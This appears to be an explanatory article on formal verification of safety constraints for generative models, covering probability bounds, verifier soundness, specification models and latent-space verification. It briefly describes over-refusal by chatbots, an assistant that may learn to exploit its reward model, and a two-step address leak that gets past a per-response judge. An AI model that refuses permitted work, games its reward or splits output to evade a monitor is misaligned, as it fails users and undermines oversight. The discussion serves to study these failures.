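# Formal Verification of Safety Constraints on Generative Models

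## Generative models, formal proof and safety constraints

A generative model is a trained program that defines a probability distribution over outputs such as text, images or motion plans, and produces new outputs by drawing from it. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar kind. In formal verification, engineers write a requirement as a precise mathematical statement and then prove that a system meets it. Chip designers use it routinely, and researchers would like to use it to prove that generative models obey safety constraints. A safety constraint states what a model's outputs or actions must never do, or may do only with a stated small probability. For instance, a pharmacy might require that its chatbot never recommend a dose above the licensed maximum.

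Formal verification does not fit generative models well. It was developed for circuits and programs that people designed piece by piece for a known purpose. Nobody writes a language model's parameters by hand, and the model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question.

### A model as a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws the event "end of text". The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

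p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁) × p(end | x, y)

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this product, without the separate prompt, as the form that many language models share. If a two-token answer has factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the last being the probability of stopping there, the model gives that answer 9 percent of the time. A language model therefore assigns a probability to each of infinitely many strings. If B is the set of responses that break a constraint, the chance of a violation on prompt x is p(B | x), the sum of the probabilities of the responses in B.

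Diffusion models are commonly used to generate images and, increasingly, robot motion. They start from random noise and change it in small steps, each computed by a neural network, until the output is finished.

### Proof and testing

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual verification procedure as a program, called a verifier, with three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and the property Φ that the system should have. The verifier returns yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. A yes means that the property holds in every case that S and E allow, including those the engineers didn't think of.

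The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed half a century ago that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. His claim is slightly too strong because, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying all of them. This is impractical for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and because the model draws its answers at random, even running every prompt once would not rule out a bad answer.

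The main form of safety testing for generative models is red-teaming, in which people (or other models) try to provoke harmful outputs. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six such exercises. One of them produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The sample was also uneven, because crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers came easily. Risks that take more skill to probe may have gone untested. Testing still has an advantage over proof, because testers can run the real product, whereas a proof concerns a mathematical description of it.

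### Sound and complete verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard criteria for judging a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every property that is true. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that many verifiers can also return "unknown", and an incomplete verifier will sometimes do so even when the property holds.

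For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because an unsound verifier can give false assurance, while a sound but incomplete one only fails to prove some safe systems safe. But either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, provided it runs on the deployed network, because it never rejects a safe system. Such a search may well approve an unsafe system, however, and a red team that declares a model safe after a week without finding a failure has much the same problem.

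*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) introduces the subject with interval arithmetic, a method that is sound but incomplete. It takes the lowest and highest values each input can have and computes the resulting limits layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network receives a number x between 0 and 1, copies it into two units a and b, and outputs a − b. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic keeps only the ranges of a and b, each from 0 to 1, and does not track that the two are equal, so it computes an output range from −1 to 1. If the output must never fall below −0.5, the network meets the requirement, but the computed range is too wide to prove it.

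The remedy is to split the input range in half. The computed output on each half then runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the proof succeeds. Repeated splitting, called branch and bound, can make an incomplete method complete, but the number of pieces, and so the computation required, may grow very fast in a network with many inputs.

Boetius and colleagues also separate sound methods from "probably sound" ones, whose proofs are valid only with a chosen probability, often because they rely on random samples. For high-risk uses, they prefer bounds that hold with certainty, but they concede that the sampling methods gain efficiency by giving up that certainty.

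### Why "no bad output is possible" usually fails

The claim that the pharmacy's chatbot cannot produce an excessive dose is almost always false if the chatbot is an ordinary language model. In its last step, the model uses the softmax function to turn a raw score sᵢ for each token into a probability, exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so in exact arithmetic every token has a positive probability. The probability of a token sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Vieira and colleagues stress that this holds even for sequences that could never appear in training data.

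Training also discourages zero probabilities, because the penalty for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, accordingly describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a small amount of probability spread almost evenly over all words.

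Much of this probability is too small to matter. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one in ten thousand, has probability 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, so nobody will ever see it. The word "possible" is too coarse because it covers both that response and one that occurs every day.

Many deployed systems are an exception because they cut off unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Every other token gets a probability of exactly zero. These cuts depend only on likelihood, so they can remove harmless continuations and keep dangerous ones. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation, including harmless ones. If a prompt makes a dangerous continuation likely enough, the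 cut won't remove it.

With k set to 1, the model gives one fixed answer per prompt, and the question is whether some input leads to a bad one. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) studies transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, and proves that for almost every setting of their parameters, every output can be reached from some input. A typical block of the network computes f(LN(v)) + v, where LN is a normalisation step that keeps its result within a fixed size. To reach a target y, one needs a vector v equal to y − f(LN(v)). Since the right-hand side stays inside a fixed ball whatever v is, it maps that ball continuously into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a v exists. The proof does not depend on how the model was trained, so safety training cannot remove this property.

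The input v can be any vector of numbers, but a user can only type tokens, each of which corresponds to one fixed vector. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly cover attacks through prompts, and that the existence of an input does not mean anyone can find it. They fed GPT-2 suitable vectors and got it to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which cannot have been in its training data. For diffusion models that use no further randomness after the initial noise, they showed that almost any image has a starting noise that leads to it.

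### Bounding the probability instead

Researchers at DeepMind had run into the problem of the over-strict requirement some years before. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, studied networks that receive an input x together with a random vector z drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. An extreme z can make such a network produce garbage, so a demand that it behave for every z would fail nearly every model, good or bad. They asked for something else:

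P(the output violates the constraint | x) ≤ ε, for every x in a given set

For every input, the requirement limits the probability, over the model's internal randomness z, that the output violates the constraint. They argued that estimating this probability from many samples would not be enough, because an estimate is not a guarantee. Their method first confines z to a box. Inside the box, it computes an upper limit on the output that is linear in z, and a standard formula gives the probability that this limit crosses the forbidden threshold. Adding the probability that z falls outside the box gives an upper bound on the true violation probability.

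Their small experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained to predict curves that rise from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.01, the computed limits rose with the input, as they should. The constraints were linear inequalities on numbers, which are very different from a property of text such as "recommends a dangerous dose". The form of the claim is nevertheless the same for language models, with p(B | x) on the left.

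How useful such a bound is depends on how often the model is used. If ε is one in a million and the chatbot answers a hundred million questions a day, the bound allows a hundred violations daily.

### What exactly gets verified

Suppose the pharmacy announces that it has verified its chatbot. It could mean quite different things by this.

The claim could be about the model's own distribution, meaning that the trained parameters, as they stand, give excessive doses a probability below ε on every prompt in some set. People tend to understand the claim this way, and this version is the hardest to prove because the proof has to account for the whole network and every possible continuation.

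The pharmacy could instead have modified the generation process so that forbidden responses get probability zero. Vieira and colleagues do this for token sequences that the model's own text encoder would never produce. They give each allowed string y the probability p(y) / Z and every other string zero, where Z is the chance that the original model produces something allowed. The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to draw a complete response, throw it away if it is forbidden, and draw again. No forbidden string can come out, however large or badly trained the model is, and the proof takes one line. The procedure needs 1/Z draws on average, so it becomes unusably slow when allowed responses are rare. It also needs an exact test for whether a response is forbidden. Vieira and colleagues can decode the tokens to text, encode the text again, and check whether they get the same tokens,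 but no comparable test exists for harmful advice.

Finally, the pharmacy could have verified the surrounding system, for example a program that reads each answer, extracts any dose and blocks the message if the dose exceeds a table of limits. The proof then covers the checker and its connections to the rest of the system, and assumes the model could output any text. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying whole systems for much the same reason. They note that it is hard to define correct object recognition for a self-driving car, but fairly easy to require that the car keep a minimum distance from everything around it.

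*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, likewise distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines models with parts such as content filters. It lists proofs about AI-written code, scaffolding (the software around a model) and containment measures as promising, but states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems. The meaning of "verified" depends on which parts an author counts as the system, since a proof about a filter does not apply to a copy of the model running without it.

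### From a proof to safety in use

*The Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". For generative models those assumptions fall under four headings, which make up the premises of an argument:

1. The specification expresses what its writers meant.
2. The model of the environment is accurate enough.
3. The proof is sound, and it is feasible to carry out.
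4. The deployed system is the verified system.

If all four premises are true, the constraint holds in use, or holds with the stated probability. The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. If a premise is false, the proof no longer gives a reason to think the system is safe, though the system is not necessarily dangerous.

Each premise can fail in the pharmacy. The rule may cap each dose but not the total, so a patient could take three doses in an hour. The checker may assume that all patients are adults when some are children. The bounds may be too loose to prove anything, or the verifier may contain a bug. The company may also replace the model a week after it is verified.

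The fourth premise can also fail in subtler ways. Verifiers analyse a network as if it were computed with exact numbers, but computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while the same sum in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such details of the machine they run on, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Because they designed the networks to deceive, the experiment shows that the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic can be exploited, but not how often it causes errors by accident.

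Conventional software offers evidence about unplanned failures. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that coordinate several computers. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, quotes their finding of 16 bugs, many of them serious, all arising from violated assumptions. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, adds a passage reporting that more than eight months of searching found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. The bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the thin layer of code between the verified part and the rest of the machine. Those specifications described how computers exchange messages, which experts can write out in full, but nobody has yet written a full specification of harmful text.

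## What a specification model is

Engineers who lack a full specification of harmful text can still write narrower requirements and check a model against those. For example, an online shop might require that its customer-service assistant, a language model with access to the order database, never reveal a customer's home address. People easily understand this requirement, but it is harder to turn into something a computer can check, and each of the usual ways of doing so gets some responses wrong.

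### Three kinds of requirement

The rule about addresses is a safety constraint. A functional specification states what a correct output is for a given input. For example, if a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, the assistant should give the date in the database. A performance requirement sets a measurable level of usefulness, accuracy, speed or cost that the system must meet while obeying its constraints. For example, the average response time must be below three seconds.

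If the shop wrote down only the safety constraint, an assistant that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would satisfy it. *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, cites anecdotal evidence of real models refusing clearly safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives the example of a model that would not explain the history of the Taliban. OR-Bench, a benchmark by Cui and colleagues (2025), therefore has one set of toxic prompts that a model should refuse and another of harmless but sensitive prompts that it should answer. A model that always refuses gets full marks on the toxic set and zero on the harmless set.

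Safeguards can also make an agent less useful, even when they improve its compliance with policies. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested language models that act as customer-service agents by calling tools such as database queries. DynaGuard, a safeguard in which a second language model checks the agent's output, raised average compliance from 38 to 74 percent for openly available models. But with one of those models, Qwen3-32B, the share of retail tasks completed within the policy fell from 25.5 to 9.6 percent. The researchers' own system, which checks tool calls against formal rules, raised that share from 25.5 to 53.3 percent.

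The shop can combine the three kinds of requirement in one formula. Let X be the set of prompts the assistant may receive and A the prompts in X that it ought to answer. B is the set of responses that reveal a customer's home address, C(x) is the set of correct responses to prompt x, and T is the response time, averaged over typical traffic:

p(B | x) ≤ ε for every x in X, and p(C(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ for every x in A, and average T ≤ t

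The assistant that always refuses passes the first and last parts, but p(C(x) | x) is zero for every question it should have answered.

Writing the formula out also exposes a conflict. When a customer asks where her own parcel is going, the correct answer contains her home address, so every response in C(x) is also in B. With ε at one in a million and δ at 0.05, no model can satisfy the formula, because the same answers would need a probability both below one in a million and above 95 percent. The shop has to rewrite the constraint to forbid revealing a customer's address to anyone else, so whether a response breaks the new constraint depends on who is asking.

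### The narrower meaning of "safety property"

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of runs. In formal methods, a safety property forbids some "bad thing" that nothing later can repair, so the term has little to do with danger. A property P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning, σ[1..k], such that no continuation of it lies in P. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls this beginning a bad prefix. The address rule is a safety property because once the assistant has sent the address to a stranger, no later message can take it back.

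A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it, so an observer can never point to a moment at which it has failed. Suppose the shop requires that a customer who reports a dangerous product eventually reaches a human. This is a liveness property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, although most people in AI safety would call it a safety requirement. If the shop adds a deadline of ten minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, since ten minutes without a human is a bad prefix. A safety property doesn't have to prevent harm, so a rule against semicolons is one too.

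Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. S is a safety property that includes P. Let L contain P together with every run outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. Either it has a continuation in P, which L includes, or all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L.

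One of their examples is program correctness. "If the program finishes, its answer is right" is a safety property, and a program that never finishes satisfies it, much as an assistant that always refuses satisfies the address rule. The liveness part of correctness is "the program finishes".

The bound p(B | x) ≤ ε describes a distribution over runs, so it is not a property in this sense. For example, a single leaked address does not refute a bound of one in a million.

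### From requirements to verdicts

The combined formula refers to the sets B and C(x), so the shop cannot use it without a procedure for deciding which responses belong to them. A specification model provides that procedure. It is a separate artefact, formal or learned, that encodes the requirements, and engineers check the generative model against it.

The simplest kind of specification model is an oracle, which takes one complete response and always returns the same yes-or-no verdict on it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying language models, uses this definition and also requires the oracle to be decidable, meaning that it always reaches a verdict in finite time. The method requires nothing else of the oracle, so it can be anything from a text search to a neural network.

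A reward model is one of several familiar things that resemble a specification model. It is a network that scores responses so that training can push a language model towards higher scores. A response that scores 7.2 ranks above one that scores 6.8, but either could be unacceptable. Seshia and colleagues describe this as a general mismatch between machine learning, which usually expresses its objectives as rewards or costs, and formal methods, which usually express them as yes-or-no conditions. Setting a pass mark turns a reward model into an oracle. But if the shop also used that reward model in training, the assistant may have learned to exploit its mistakes, and a check against the same model would not reveal this.

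A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method of scoring the answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, for example, covers 400 prompts and 81 models, and a classifier judges whether each reply is safe. Only the classifier is a specification model, because it can judge replies to prompts outside the 400. Different judges can also score replies to the same prompts. The page's results come from a leaderboard that uses a different classifier from the original HarmBench.

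An output filter, such as the pharmacy's dose checker, could use the same code as a specification model. But a filter changes what customers receive, while a specification model lets engineers work out how often the unfiltered model breaks the rule. Wadhwa and colleagues want to know that rate because users of an open model can remove its filter.

Codes of conduct are further from a formal specification. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", but it gives no procedure for deciding whether "she lives next to the old mill" breaks that commitment. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI wrote the document mainly for humans, and that its rubrics help with grey areas "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". OpenAI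 had to build separate evaluations to measure how well its models comply.

### Rules about the text

Suppose Maria Keller, a customer, lives at 14 Mill Lane, and a stranger asks the assistant about her. The shop's simplest option is to list every customer's address as a forbidden string. A response breaks the rule if it contains any string on the list. Wadhwa and colleagues used such a list in their privacy test, with 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron.

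The list is easy to reason about because later text cannot remove a forbidden string once it has appeared. A verifier can therefore stop as soon as it finds one and count every continuation as a violation. But the list does not catch "her house is number fourteen, on the lane by the old mill". Checking the list against the database takes no special skill, but the auditor would have to see every customer's address. The shop would also have to update the list whenever a customer joined or moved.

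A pattern rule avoids the need for a list. It could forbid any number followed by one or more capitalised words and then a word for a street:

[0-9]+ ([A-Z][a-z]+ )+(Street|Road|Lane)

This catches the address of a customer who joined this morning. It also catches "the museum is at 20 Castle Street", which is a good answer to someone collecting a parcel nearby, and it misses "Rose Cottage, Little Barton".

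Such patterns correspond to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read a text one character at a time. Algorithms can decide whether one such pattern catches everything another catches, so the shop could prove that a revised rule is no weaker than the old one. Any competent programmer could audit the rule. Wadhwa and colleagues detected insecure C and C++ code with a more elaborate rule of this type, which combined text patterns with searches of the code's syntax.

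### A rule about database calls

The shop could instead regulate how the assistant gets hold of addresses. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "once", where "once" means "at some earlier point". The rule would be:

always (read_address(c) → once login(c))

The assistant may read customer c's address only if c logged in earlier in the conversation. Kamath and colleagues wrote a similar rule for their retail agent. Before the agent fetches an order's details, it must have successfully looked up the user by email, and that user must own the order.

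The variable c ensures that the login and the address belong to the same person. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes metric first-order temporal logic for such policies because the logic can refer to the data in each call and a general-purpose monitoring program already exists for it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) offers three operators that look back over the history: "previous", "once" and "since". With "since", the shop could require that the customer has not logged out after logging in.

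However, plain temporal logic cannot count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that temporal logic can express "an alarm goes off within k steps" but not a limit on the rate of false alarms. Many performance requirements are rates or averages, so expressing them requires a logic with arithmetic.

The database rule doesn't depend on wording. If the assistant never receives Maria's address from the database, it can't leak the address from there by paraphrasing it or splitting it across several messages. But the address might also appear elsewhere, such as in another customer's delivery note that says "if I'm out, leave it with Maria Keller at 14 Mill Lane". If that customer logs in and her son-in-law then borrows the phone to ask about the order, the assistant reads him the note without accessing Maria's record. The rule can also be too strict, since reading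 Maria's record without a login would count as a violation even if she had given the public library as her delivery address.

If a program blocks every call that would break a rule, the sequence of calls obeys the rule whatever text the model produces. In *LEANGUARD*, the checks (for instance, that an order belongs to the logged-in customer) are definitions in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The theorems are about the same code that runs, which removes one way for the deployed system to differ from the verified one. An auditor would need to read the logic and know which database fields might contain an address, and few people can do both. The proofs also don't establish that the formula matches what the shop meant.

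### Learned judges

A trained classifier can use context that a pattern ignores. The model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter (2026) describes a network of 1.5 billion parameters that labels eight kinds of personal information in a text. One label, "private_address", marks a location associated with a private person. The shop's rule would be that no part of a response may receive this label.

OpenAI warns that the filter can wrongly flag public places when the context is ambiguous. If the customer had asked about the museum and the assistant replied only "it's at 20 Castle Street", the filter might well flag the reply. The filter may also do worse on text in languages other than English. Users can adjust it to flag more or less text, and each setting is in effect a different oracle, so the shop has to commit to its settings before anyone proves anything.

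Once the classifier and the violation threshold are fixed, a verifier can bound the probability that the assistant produces a response that the classifier flags. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with Detoxify, a classifier of toxic language, and counted a toxicity score of 0.5 or more as a violation. An auditor would learn very little from reading the parameters of such a network. OpenAI lets anyone download its Privacy Filter, so outsiders can at least test it on labelled examples from their own field. OpenAI cautions against treating it as a "universal privacy oracle".

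The shop could also ask a second language model, "Could a reader of this message work out where a customer lives?" This judge would probably recognise "number fourteen, on the lane by the old mill" as an address. But if it samples its answers at random, the same response may pass one time and fail the next, so the judge isn't an oracle. Wadhwa and colleagues allow a language-model judge only if it runs deterministically, for example by always choosing the most probable token. The question and the model's parameters also have to stay fixed, and ideally the hardware too, because small rounding differences can change a close decision.

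The stranger could still get the address in two steps. He asks for Maria's house number and the assistant replies "14", then he asks for the street and it replies "Mill Lane". A judge that reads one response at a time may pass both. Giving the judge the whole conversation would solve this, but the verifier would then have to account for every possible conversation instead of every possible response. Benchmarks have the same weakness. *Beyond Over-Refusal* criticises earlier tests of excessive refusal for using mostly single prompts.

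Everyone at the shop can read the question given to the judge model, including managers and lawyers who could not read a formula. An auditor cannot read how the judge reaches its answer, and can at best compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. A proof would establish how often the judge objects to the assistant's responses, but not how often it is right.

### Simulating the reader

The address rule exists because somebody might turn up at Maria's door. A simulation could model that directly. It would give an imaginary reader a map, a telephone directory and everything the assistant has disclosed, then count the houses where Maria could still live. If fewer than fifty remained, the response would break the constraint. Such a simulation could catch the paraphrase and the split address, and it would not flag the museum.

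The simulation's verdicts depend on what the simulated reader knows. A stranger with a map would learn almost nothing from "She's in the house with the blue door", but a former husband who knows the village may need no other information to find her. A proof about the simulation would hold only for the simulated reader. To audit the simulation, the shop would need people who understand how stalkers and fraudsters find their victims, as well as programmers to check the code.

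In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose explicit models of the surroundings for vehicles and robots. These models list objects, their positions and their relations in a form that other programs can query. The researchers concede that errors from noisy sensors and gaps in knowledge carry over into the models. The knowledge and motives of a person looking for an address would be even harder to represent.

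### What a proof leaves out

Let F be the set of responses that a specification model forbids, and B, as before, the set that really reveal an address. Every response in B is either in F or among the leaks that the specification model misses, so:

p(B | x) ≤ p(F | x) + p(B but not F | x)

A proof can bound the first term on the right. For the list of strings, anyone can see exactly what F contains, but the second term includes every paraphrase. For the language-model judge, the second term is probably much smaller, but nobody can calculate it, so the shop would have to estimate it by having people read responses.

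Suppose a verifier proves that p(F | x) is at most one in a million on some prompt, and reviewers read 3,000 of the assistant's responses to that prompt without finding a leak that the judge missed. With 95 percent confidence, the rate of missed leaks is below about one in a thousand. The upper bound on the total leak rate is therefore also about one in a thousand, and proving a bound on p(F | x) a hundred times smaller would hardly change it.

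Wadhwa and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on the oracle, but reply that benchmarks and red-teaming rely on the same oracles, so an unreliable oracle undermines those too. This is fair for automated scoring. Human testers, however, can notice a kind of leak nobody thought of and revise the rule, whereas a proof covers only the rule chosen beforehand.

The shop could combine several forms and forbid whatever any of them flags. This would miss fewer leaks, but false alarms would add up and eventually prevent the assistant from telling anyone where the museum is. The shop could also put a learned judge inside a formal rule. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) does this for an experimental NASA rover that must reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. The temporal formula is short and readable, but whether the rover is "on the path" or has met the cone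 depends on CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a caption. A score above 0.4 counts as true. An engineer can check the formula by hand without knowing whether 0.4 is the right threshold.

Zheng and colleagues would rather use large learned models as assistants than as trusted oracles, and reserve formal proof for components whose correct behaviour people can specify. The shop can follow this advice for addresses, at least those stored in known database fields. If it also wants the assistant never to humiliate a customer, it has no such field to protect, and a learned judge may be the only specification it can get.

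## Using a learned model as the specification

The shop's specification models judged what the assistant wrote, but other requirements are hard to formalise because nobody can describe the inputs. Suppose a carmaker wants proof that its braking network recognises a pedestrian from any angle. The network receives a grid of pixel values, and nobody can write an equation that holds for exactly the grids that show a pedestrian. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) observe that anyone who could find the number and position of pedestrians in an image without error would already have solved the carmaker's problem.

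A trained model can take the place of the missing equation. Let g be a generator, here a network that turns a few numbers z into a realistic image. One of these numbers, called latent variables, might set the viewing angle and another the light. If f is the braking network, the requirement becomes:

f(g(z)) = "pedestrian" for every z in Z

The region Z might contain every angle from 0 to 360 degrees and every light level between dusk and noon. Since g and f are both neural networks, running one after the other forms a single larger network with only a few inputs, and a neural-network verifier can try to prove properties of it.

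In most of this work, the generative model is the specification, and the network being checked is a classifier or a controller. In the pharmacy and shop examples, the generative model was the network being checked. A proof about f(g(z)), where g is the generator and f is the network being checked, does not show that the generator's images are good, although some researchers also use proofs in latent space to alter the generator.

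### How a verifier checks the combined network

Suppose a generator with one latent variable produces two-pixel images, g(z) = (z, 1 − z) for z between 0 and 1. The network being checked adds the pixels, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, and the engineers want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.5. This is false for arbitrary pixel values between 0 and 1, because the image (1, 1) gives 2. But g never produces that image. The pixels in its images always sum to 1, so the bound holds for every image it can produce.

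Interval arithmetic fails at first, as it did with the earlier network that computed a − b. Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so it gives an output range of [0, 2], ignoring the link between the pixels that the generator was supposed to provide. Splitting the range of z at 0.5 recovers enough of that link to prove the limit of 1.5. On the lower half, x₁ runs from 0 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1, so the sum lies in [0.5, 1.5]. On the upper half, the two pixels' ranges swap and the sum has the same bounds.

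Proving a tighter limit takes more pieces. On a piece of width w the computed range is [1 − w, 1 + w], so proving a limit of 1.1 takes ten pieces. Cutting each of four latent variables into ten would give 10,000 pieces, while cutting each of 128 pixels into ten would give 10¹²⁸. The generator therefore reduces the computation needed for the proof, as well as making it possible to state the requirement.

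Other verifiers use constraint solving. They write the networks as equations, add the negation of the property, and search for a solution, which would be a counterexample. In the example, the solver receives x₁ = z, x₂ = 1 − z, y = x₁ + x₂, 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 and y > 1.5. Substitution gives y = 1, so no solution exists and the property holds, without any splitting.

Real networks are harder to verify because they contain ReLUs, units that output max(0, v). The solver may have to consider v ≤ 0 and v > 0 separately for each unit, and twenty units allow about a million combinations. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) bases its specification language on linear real arithmetic, a logic of linear inequalities over the real numbers. This logic is decidable, so an algorithm can always settle the question in principle, but in practice the size of the network limits what verifiers can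 do.

### From simulators to generators

Girard-Satabin and colleagues started from the simulators that carmakers already use to train and test their software. A simulator takes a configuration s, which lists such things as the weather and the position of each pedestrian, and returns an image g(s). The property to prove has the form:

Φ(s, f(g(s))) for every configuration s

Because Φ can refer to s, the verifier can read the pedestrians' positions from s instead of finding them in the image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest dividing the driving software into a perception part p, which recovers the configuration from the image, and a reasoning part, which chooses an action. The carmaker would prove once that p(g(s)) is always within some small distance of s. For countries with different traffic rules, the carmaker would repeat only the proof for the reasoning part. That proof is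 much easier because the reasoning part's inputs are a short list of facts.

In their very simple demonstration, obstacles were single white pixels on a black image, and the network had to output a change of direction whenever one appeared in the bottom half. The researchers report in the abstract that the network passed, but left the experimental results to a later version of the paper. They also had not yet built a way to translate a realistic simulator into logical formulas, which would be a large job for a program with thousands of parameters.

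A learned generator avoids this translation because it is already a neural network. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used one to check a controller that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using images from a camera on the right wing. They trained the generator on 10,000 flight simulator images, reduced to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. It was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two latent variables for everything else, such as whether a painted dash is in view.

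The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that the combined network could output, splitting the inputs where the bounds were too loose. The researchers then used the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could be in next. If no sequence of these steps led off the runway, the starting cell was safe. The results for the remaining cells were inconclusive, because the bounds allow some movements that can't happen.

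The proof showed that the aircraft would reach a region near the centre of the runway within 16 seconds and stay there if it started anywhere within the edges with a heading error below 10 degrees. This result holds only for generated images.

Katz and colleagues also changed the specification. In their first results, the generator often produced faulty images when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they cut the range from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8. This was reasonable, and they checked that the smaller range still covered the training images about as well. But the choice of Z is part of the specification, so an auditor would need to know the reason for narrowing it.

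### Leaving out the pixels

Expanding a few latent variables into a large image and then reducing it to a classification takes unnecessary computation, and the computed bounds get looser at every layer. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, which skips the image during verification. The classifier and the generative model share an encoder, a network that turns an image into latent variables, so the verifier only has to follow a range of latent values through the last part of the classifier. Training optimizes the classifier both for accuracy and for bounds tight enough for verification.

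An auditor using AuditAI writes "unit tests", such as whether an eyeglasses detector gives the right answer as the angle of the face varies. Each test produces a verified error, the share of test images for which the method could not prove the answer right throughout a given latent range. For the eyeglasses test, the verified error was 1 percent for a latent range of 0.5, 20 percent for 1.0 and 48 percent for 2.0. For a detector of pneumonia in chest X-rays, it was 2, 12 and 43 percent for the same ranges.

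On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that AuditAI covered image changes about 20 percent larger than those covered by a method that varies pixels directly. Both methods had a verified error of 88 percent in this comparison, so neither could prove the right answer for most images. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 25 percent at a verified accuracy of 88 percent, which does not match its tables.

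Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, also avoid using pixels in the proof. They split the classifier in two and add layers that turn the front part's output into latent variables. These layers are invertible, so they can be run backwards to recover their input. The verifier runs a region of latent space backwards through these layers, then forwards through the back part of the classifier. A decoder turns latent variables into images, but only for training and for displaying counterexamples.

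They tried three kinds of region. A segment is the line between the latent values of two images, such as a head facing left and the same head facing right. An axis varies a single latent variable trained to represent one attribute, such as rotation. The third kind varies every latent variable at once, and they could prove fewer than 10 percent of their queries for it, even when the variation was very small.

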